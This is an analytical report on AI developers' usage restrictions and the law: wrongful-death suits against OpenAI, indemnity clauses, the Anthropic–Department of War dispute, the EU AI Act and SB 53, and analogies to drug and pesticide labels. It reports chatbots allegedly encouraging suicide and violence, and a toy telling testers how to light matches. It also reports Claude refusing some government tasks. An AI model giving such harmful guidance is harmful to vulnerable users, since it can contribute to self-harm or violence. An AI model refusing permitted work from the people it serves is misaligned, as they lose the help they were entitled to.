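The contractual part of this defence looks weak because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and lets their heirs do so if the minor dies. The terms are more useful to OpenAI as evidence that Raine used the product in a way the company had forbidden, which could reduce the company's share of the blame.

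The same defence would be weaker still against people who never used ChatGPT. One group of cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that their estates are suing OpenAI separately. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg had broken its rules, but being related to him did not mean Adams had agreed to them.

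No court appears to have ruled yet on whether breaking the terms defeats claims like these. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on whether the state cases would resolve all the same claims, so it doesn't show what the judge thinks of OpenAI's terms.

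Newman and Sawicki (2026) argue in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that terms users seldom read can shift legal risk onto them and even remove their right to bring certain claims. To limit this, they discuss voiding the worst clauses and penalising companies that keep using unenforceable ones. A penalty would help where voiding alone does not, because even an invalid clause can discourage someone from calling a lawyer. The AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* examined the terms of six generative AI services and found conflicts with the EU's consumer-law standards of good faith, transparency and balance.

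### Who pays under an indemnity

Meta's Llama licence requires anyone who uses the model to indemnify Meta against third-party claims "arising out of or related to" their use or distribution of it, which means covering Meta's losses from those claims. If a start-up built a symptom checker on Llama and a patient sued both companies over dangerous advice it gave, Meta could ask the start-up to pay Meta's legal costs and any damages.

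Meta's clause applies even if the start-up has followed Meta's acceptable-use policy. Anthropic's commercial terms, by contrast, require customers to defend Anthropic against claims over the customers' own breaches. Meta's clause gives an integrator a reason to avoid risky products even when the policy allows them, but no extra reason to follow the policy itself.

An indemnity may also hold up better than a use restriction. Henderson and Lemley do not discuss indemnities, but they note that courts are less likely to find a contract preempted when it includes a promise to pay, as an indemnity does. But the patient can still sue Meta, which gets its money back only if the start-up can afford to pay. Courts also tend to want clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. And a firm three steps down a chain of relabelled copies may never have agreed to indemnify anyone.

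### Warnings and foreseeable misuse

American product-liability law makes sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning, and an adequate warning doesn't necessarily excuse a defective design. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many judges follow, generally requires a safer design if one is reasonably practical and a warning would leave significant risk. For example, a saw manufacturer can't just attach a label saying "keep fingers clear" if a cheap guard would keep fingers away from the blade.

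The same reasoning could apply to Kumma, the talking bear that told testers how to light matches. If a child had been burned after such a conversation, a notice on the box about adult supervision might not have protected FoloToy. The company said it had strengthened its safeguards in about a week, which a lawyer could cite as evidence that a safer design was practical.

The safer design is harder to identify for a general chatbot. The Raines' lawyers could argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations or alerted a parent. OpenAI could reply that ending a conversation might isolate someone in crisis, and that alerts would expose private conversations and often be mistaken. A court would have to weigh these risks against the lives a different design might save, and a line in the usage policy wouldn't settle that question.

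Misuse is a defence, but sellers have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even if the manual says to sit. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the seller couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, the user's carelessness may still reduce the damages.

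OpenAI called Raine's use "unforeseeable", but it had written a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and trained the model to direct people to crisis services, which suggests that it expected some users to have such conversations. The published rule could therefore help the family show foreseeability as well as help OpenAI show misuse. An integrator that ignores a limitation statement faces a similar problem. A hospital supplier that had read OpenAI's warning about invented text in Whisper's transcripts could hardly call an invented drug in a transcript unforeseeable.

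Courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The ruling did not decide whether the design was defective, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

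The ChatGPT cases may go further. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines claim ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Foreseeability is also at issue in a suit by a widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case because it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is stronger than the one in Raine, because it is much easier to predict that some users will be suicidal than to predict a particular attack. But the widow may only need to show that OpenAI should have expected some users to be violent, and courts differ on how specifically a defendant must have been able to foresee the harm.

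On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the states' earlier claims against Meta. OpenAI may again point to users who broke its rules, but the states can ask why it kept serving those users.

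## What happens when a powerful customer rejects the restrictions?

Suspending or suing an integrator works best when the developer is the stronger party. A developer that cuts off a tutoring company loses a small customer, but one that refuses a government may lose a large customer and also be punished. This happened to Anthropic in 2026 in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

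### Two uses that Anthropic excluded

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts both sides agreed on. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

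Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the department did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

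In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026),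 he pointed out that the department was treating the company as a danger to national security in one threat and Claude as essential to it in the other.

### From the deadline to the courts

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

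The department's formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. A company that built fighter jets could still use Claude to run its payroll, for example.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and that nothing in the record suggested Anthropic would sabotage its model. The day after finalising the designation, the department had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose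 another supplier, and *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the final order preserves that right.

In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined in April to suspend the second designation. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the judges called Anthropic's refusal to permit the two uses the "impetus" for the designation.

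On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply-risk designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also accepted that Claude posed a security risk, partly because Anthropic trains restrictions into the model. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

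The courts disagreed partly because the statutes before them are worded differently. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The one before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, wording that fits an American supplier more easily. But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, which the difference in wording doesn't explain.

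On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic had won against the government-wide ban but remained excluded from the department's own systems.

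### Who should decide how a state uses a model?

The department's main argument is that the president and Congress should decide what the military may do, because they are elected and accountable to voters and Anthropic is not. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The department also had a practical objection, that commanders need to know software will work, and a dispute about what a contract allows could arise in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call it in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. That would work poorly in an emergency. Lawfare reports that government lawyers added that Anthropic might build undisclosed limits into Claude to reflect its private view of morality.

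Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions covered broad categories of use fixed in advance. Amodei defended the exception for fully autonomous weapons by saying that current models were not reliable enough for them, though he said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help improve them. He defended the surveillance exception by arguing that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, also told the D.C. Circuit that existing law did not adequately protect people from this.

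The argument about weapons is easier to defend because it is essentially a limitation statement, and a developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails. But the department runs its own tests before approving a model and could reasonably trust those instead. The surveillance argument depends much less on technical knowledge. Anthropic was declining to help with something that might be legal, as companies often do, and the department could look for another supplier.

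The limit set by "all lawful uses" can also shift. Government lawyers are usually the first to judge what is lawful, sometimes for classified programmes that few outsiders can challenge. The department's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite the policy. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore accepts future rules as well as current ones.

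### Did the bans change any actual use?

There is no public evidence that the department dropped a surveillance programme or a weapon because of Anthropic's terms. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The department could have ignored the terms without Anthropic finding out.

The court record includes two reports of Claude refusing government requests. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, so the refusals were unrelated to the military's contract, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. Government lawyers said that Claude had also refused tasks for the Pentagon, according to Courthouse News. Such refusals would show that a model's training can constrain a government user,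 whatever the contract allows.

In the second incident, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's role in an overseas military operation. The D.C. Circuit cited the resulting dispute as a reason for the department's uncertainty. Yet Michael wrote in the memo justifying the designation that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and there is no sign that Anthropic tried to stop it.

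The dispute shows that the department was determined to remove the bans, but not what it would have done without them. It may have wanted to do what they forbade. It could also have objected on principle without any such plans, since Hegseth opposed any supplier having a veto.

### The replacements and their terms

The department replaced Claude fairly quickly. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). By September, Michael said, about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this included all the work on Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses to analyse intelligence. In October the BBC reported that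 the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

Michael also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the move shows the department could stop relying on its main supplier in a little over six months.

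OpenAI published parts of its agreement with the department. The agreement permits all lawful purposes but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an additional clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone.

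OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms differ considerably on weapons. If the department relaxed its policy on human control, OpenAI's restriction would loosen too, while Anthropic's ban would have stayed in place. Their terms on surveillance look closer, though much would depend on how the department interpreted "intentional". xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in the week of Anthropic's deadline.

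The same language may spread to civilian agencies. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates many of the government's purchases, proposed a standard clause that would let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. A developer that wanted to keep its own list of prohibited uses would then have to negotiate an exception or give up those sales.

### Developers that rewrote their own rules

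Other developers had already made room for military customers, without a public ultimatum:

| Developer | Earlier rule | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development | January 2024: removed "military and warfare" but still banned using its services to develop or use weapons |
| Meta | Banned military uses in the Llama licence | November 2024: made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, later extended to allies |
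| Google | Pledged in 2018 not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: removed the list and promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools, so the rewrite made the policy consistent with existing work. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

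Meta's change is harder to see in the licence, because the ban on military use still applied to everyone else. A small foreign defence company reading the licence would conclude that it couldn't use Llama, while Meta's exception allowed Lockheed Martin to use it. Meta announced the exception days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Llama despite the ban.

Google's pledge restricted its own conduct rather than its customers'. It followed employee protests in 2018 over the company's work on Project Maven, the programme behind the system that later ran Claude. Google let that contract lapse, but Palantir took on much of the work and the military still got its system. Something similar has now happened with Claude.

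### Exceptions that outsiders can't read

A developer can also keep its public policy unchanged and agree to different terms with a large customer. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it would make exceptions for selected government agencies, for uses such as foreign intelligence analysis. It said other restrictions would remain, including those on weapons and malicious cyber operations. Yet by January 2026 the military's terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Someone who had read the public policy and the 2024 announcement would probably have guessed wrong about what the military was allowed to do.

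Some exceptions are reasonable. A rule against writing malware makes sense for anonymous customers, but a government team may need malware to test its own defences. Outsiders, however, can't judge an exception they don't know exists. Much of what is public about the military's terms emerged because its dispute with Anthropic went to court. If Anthropic had accepted the department's wording in January, its public policy might not have changed.

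### Do policies bind only weak customers?

Most of this evidence supports the view that policies bind only customers without bargaining power. OpenAI, Meta and Google changed their positions, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for the military before the dispute began. The algebra-tutoring company, by contrast, has to accept the published terms or leave.

Anthropic's refusal is the exception. Keeping two bans cost the company a customer worth up to $200 million, and it told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions. The bans limited what Anthropic was willing to sell, but they didn't constrain the department for long because other developers were willing to supply it on terms it accepted.

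The second view is that publishing a restriction makes it harder to abandon. In a January 2026 essay, which Lin quotes, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a quiet compromise would have been embarrassing. Public attention also seems to have pushed OpenAI into adding its surveillance clause. But when OpenAI removed its published ban on military uses in 2024, it faced little more than some critical press coverage, so publication alone doesn't make a rule hard to drop. Publication seems to matter more when employees, customers or reporters are prepared to object.

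Publicity can also make a restriction harder to keep. The department had tolerated the two bans for about two years, and Lin concluded that the department punished Anthropic for arguing about them in public. A government might overlook an awkward clause in a private contract but may feel it has to respond once the supplier's chief executive defends the clause in the newspapers.

Few customers could respond as the department did. A bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can switch suppliers, but it can't tell other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. Even a government has less power over a foreign supplier, which may be part of why Microsoft could withdraw services from an Israeli military unit without comparable consequences.

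The next developer to face such a demand in the United States will have to consider the D.C. Circuit's ruling. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If the ruling stands, a developer that insists on its own limits risks losing more than the contract under negotiation, so it has a strong reason to accept "all lawful uses" at the start.

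## When does regulation give a stated intended use force?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government used its power to get rid of a developer's limits. Governments can also back such limits, by making it illegal for users to ignore them or by basing a developer's legal duties on what it has written about its product. The European Union's AI Act does both. It covers most civilian work but excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have helped Anthropic.

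### The EU AI Act, step by step

The Act assigns most duties to two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The algebra-tutoring company is the provider of its app, even though it rents the underlying model. A school that uses the app is a deployer.

Article 3 of the Act, in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. If people could be expected to use the system in some other way, the Act calls that "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

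An AI system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing loan applicants among the high-risk uses. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and assess its compliance before putting it on the market.

Under Article 13, the provider must also write instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, including foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, the instructions must cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. Most model cards contain far less information.

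Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to ensure they follow these instructions. They must monitor the system, and if following the instructions might be dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppose the instructions for an exam-marking system limit it to typed answers. A school that feeds it scanned handwriting would be breaking the law, even if its contract with the supplier doesn't mention handwriting.

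Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended articles.

The duty to follow instructions applies only to high-risk systems, so it gives no force to a limitation statement for an ordinary chatbot. Providers also write the instructions, so they could protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. They have some reason not to, since very narrow instructions would put off customers.

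### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a developer sells a general chatbot whose terms exclude hiring decisions. A furniture retailer uploads the CVs of 400 applicants for a warehouse job and asks the chatbot to rank them. Evaluating candidates is a high-risk use, so someone ought to have the provider's duties.

If all the developer's documents exclude hiring, the chatbot is not high-risk as sold. The retailer has given it a high-risk purpose and would probably become its provider. The retailer would then have to assess the chatbot's risks and accuracy and write technical documentation, which few furniture shops could do. As the deployer, it would also have to assign a competent person to oversee the system and tell applicants about it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is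 high-risk, so letting a manager make the final choice wouldn't remove these duties.

It isn't certain that using the chatbot this way counts as modifying its purpose. The intended purpose is by definition the one the provider specified, so the retailer may only be misusing the product, and possibly nobody would then have the provider's duties. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), argues that the user of a general-purpose system defines its purpose and may become the provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report on responsibility in the AI supply chain, notes that the intended purpose of such systems can be hard to discern. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on Article 25. A retailer that writes AI ranking into its recruitment procedure would be a clearer case of modifying the purpose than a manager who pastes in some CVs once.

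A consistent exclusion protects the developer. If the retailer becomes the provider, the developer no longer has that role for the ranking system. The original provider normally has to give the new one documentation, access for testing and information about known limitations and failures. But under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, this duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignores the exclusion therefore has no right to this help.

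The exclusion gives much less protection to a developer that contradicts it. Suppose the developer's website features a recruiter who used the chatbot to screen CVs. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an exclusion in the terms is not enough if the developer's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The chatbot would be high-risk from the start, and the developer would be its provider. A developer is no safer if its documents don't mention hiring. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable.

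Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies both allow AI in hiring if a person reviews the results. On the Commission's reading of the Act, a general chatbot sold under either policy could count as high-risk. The easiest way to avoid that would be to ban all use in hiring, in the policy and in all the marketing. But such a ban would be less informative than the current conditions, because it might reflect legal caution rather than a known weakness in the model. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

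Responsibility is much clearer if a software company builds a CV-ranking product on the developer's API and sells it under its own name. The software company is then the provider. A retailer that buys the product is a deployer and must follow the product's instructions. The software company and the developer must agree in writing on what information and technical help the developer will supply.

### What developers must tell integrators

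The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires them to give integrators documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. According to EU-OSHA's summary of the Act (2024), Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is intended for, the systems it can be built into, its acceptable-use policy, its licence and information about its training data.

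Annex XII has no separate item for limitations, so a developer could fill in every item without mentioning that its model is weak at geometry, although this would arguably breach the general requirement in Article 53. Models released under free and open-source licences are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An integrator using a small open-weight model may therefore have only the model card, and cards for less popular models often have little detail.

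Unlike the EU, China makes developers enforce some limits on use. According to Klyman, its 2023 rules require providers of generative AI services to act against users who break the law, for instance by warning them, limiting functions or suspending the service. But this duty covers the state's list of forbidden uses, not the developer's.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that would give intended-use statements the most force:

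| Date | Rules that apply from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers, including documentation for integrators |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and exam marking, including the duty to follow instructions |
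| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

So the retailer in the example has no duties under the high-risk rules yet. If a vendor puts a CV-ranking product on the market before December 2027, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one.

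Enforcement so far has concerned developers, not integrators that exceeded a stated limit. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 developers and covered safety, copyright and transparency. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI labs as the first test of the rules.

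Integrators may not be paying much attention either. A writer for TIC's en la Web, who advises companies that build on other firms' models, found that clients usually regarded the requests as OpenAI's problem. Yet the Act gives integrators a channel for complaining about a developer's documentation and so getting it improved, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The report also notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who would coordinate their national enforcement. This delay matters more for integrators than anything the AI Office has done, because national authorities will supervise most companies that deploy high-risk systems.

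The new ban on intimate images relies less on the developer's stated purpose. It covers systems made to generate such images, and also systems for which they are a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Usage restrictions can be part of those safeguards, but the provider must reliably prevent the images and correct reported misuse. A licence clause alone would probably not be enough, since Stable Diffusion's did not stop people from making deepfake variants of the model.

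### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish, among other things, its intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on its use, which they can do in a system card or model card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and follow a published safety framework. The state can fine these large developers up to $1 million per violation.

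SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to write a statement, but it gives integrators no new reason to read or obey one. It doesn't require integrators to keep within the intended uses, pass the restrictions on, or test a model before using it for something else. It also doesn't require developers to enforce their restrictions. If Anthropic published a ban on unreviewed exam marking and then ignored a tutoring company that broke it, neither company would violate SB 53.

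The required contents also have gaps. A developer must disclose assessments of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, but doesn't have to report ordinary weaknesses, such as invented citations. Only generally applicable restrictions must be public, so a developer apparently doesn't have to disclose an exception it has negotiated with one large customer, such as the one Anthropic negotiated with the military.

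SB 53 might still help indirectly. A published restriction makes it harder for an integrator to claim that nobody warned it, and the Federal Trade Commission used vendors' warnings this way against Rite Aid. The withdrawn US rule on health-record software went further than SB 53 in one respect, by requiring vendors to show users information about known risks.

### Pesticide labels: users must obey

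US pesticide law is the closest existing model for a usage policy with the force of law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews each pesticide's label before sale, including the crops, doses and protective equipment it specifies. Federal law then makes it illegal to use the product in a way inconsistent with its label. The law allows some harmless departures, such as applying less than the stated dose or treating an unlisted pest on a listed crop, which farmers can usually do unless the label forbids it.

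Even these rules don't guarantee compliance. In 2017 many American farmers began spraying new versions of the weedkiller dicamba over crops bred to tolerate it. Dicamba can drift onto neighbouring fields, so the labels set limits on factors such as wind speed and sprayer height. By that October, state officials were investigating about 2,700 complaints, and the weed scientist Kevin Bradley estimated that drift had damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans. In 2020 a federal appeals court cancelled the registrations of three dicamba products, partly because the EPA had ignored evidence that farmers would find the label very difficult to follow.

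Some of the damage may have occurred even when farmers followed the label, so the amount of damage doesn't measure how often they violated it. But the case shows that a legal duty has little effect if users can't realistically comply. A rule that teachers must carefully review every AI-marked exam could fail for the same reason in a school that bought the system because it had too few teachers.

The soybean growers could also see their damaged leaves and complain. A job applicant whom a chatbot ranked 380th out of 400 sees only a rejection email, so the authorities would get far fewer complaints about AI.

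A more basic difference is who writes the rules. A pesticide has a limited number of uses, and a public agency reviews its label. AI developers write their own usage policies, can change them at short notice, and use them to forbid competition as well as harm. If breaking any term were illegal, a company could in effect create offences by editing its policy. A legislature could give legal force only to terms that a regulator had approved, but no regulator could review every use of a general-purpose model. Listing a few high-risk uses in law, as the EU does, seems more workable.

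### Drug labels: doctors may depart from them

Drug labels bind the seller much more than the user. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular conditions, and the manufacturer may not market it for others. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children. But doctors may prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a condition or type of patient that the label doesn't cover.

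Physicians often prescribe drugs off-label. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used 2001 US survey data on 160 common drugs to estimate that 21% of use was off-label, and that 73% of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. Rates vary with setting and method. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 primary-care patients in Quebec and found that 11.8% of prescriptions were off-label.

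Eguale and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for differences between patients, off-label use had a 44% higher rate of adverse events than approved use. But when strong evidence supported an off-label use, the rate was about the same as for approved uses. This suggests that departing from a label is dangerous mainly when the new use lacks strong evidence. It also supports treating "out of scope" on a model card as an instruction to test first.

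There is less reason to trust an integrator's judgement than a doctor's. A doctor has years of training, a licence to lose and patients who may come back with side effects, and an integrator may have none of these. The restriction on marketing would also do little for general-purpose models. It works for drugs because an approved drug has a short list of uses, whereas developers advertise their models for almost everything. Researchers can calculate off-label rates for drugs because medical records link a drug to a diagnosis, but no comparable record links requests to a language model with the decisions people make from the answers.

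### Do boxed warnings change prescribing?

The FDA's strongest warning on a drug label is a boxed warning, printed inside a black border at the top. Research on these warnings is probably the best evidence of how professionals respond to a prominent official limitation statement.

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who took certain other medicines or had certain illnesses. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) compared prescriptions at three sites in the years before and after. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another and from 60% to 58% at the third. The manufacturer stopped ordinary US sales in 2000.

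Other warnings had larger effects. In April 2005 the FDA warned that newer antipsychotic drugs increased deaths among elderly patients with dementia. *Impact of FDA Black Box Advisory on Antipsychotic Medication Use* (Dorsey et al., 2010) reports that use had been growing quickly but fell in the following year, by 19% among patients with dementia and 2% overall. The warning seems to have mainly affected the patients it concerned, although most use in that group continued.

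Doctors can also overreact to warnings. From 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thinking in children and adolescents. *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) estimated that use fell by 31% among adolescents and by about 15% among adults, to whom the warnings mostly didn't apply. Drug poisonings among adolescents rose by 22%, which the researchers took as a sign of more suicide attempts. Critics have disputed that measure, and heavy press coverage makes it hard to isolate the effect of the warnings.

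Dusetzina and colleagues' 2012 review of 49 studies found similarly mixed results, with some FDA warnings having large effects and others little or none. The cisapride warning may have failed because doctors had to check each patient against a long list of drugs and illnesses, which is much harder than remembering to be careful with one group of patients. If so, a short, specific limit on a model card, such as "do not use for geometry", should work better than ten pages of possible failures.

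Even so, the results for AI would probably be worse. Pharmacists and prescribing software can catch a dangerous drug combination after a doctor misses it, and most integrators have no equivalent. A developer may also replace the model behind an API before integrators have read about its weaknesses, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same after the warning appears.

### Medical devices: the seller's claims decide

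Medical-device law is the closest parallel to the EU AI Act, because under both, the seller's claims help determine which rules apply. In the United States, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and the FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertising and other evidence. Some software that supports doctors is exempt if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

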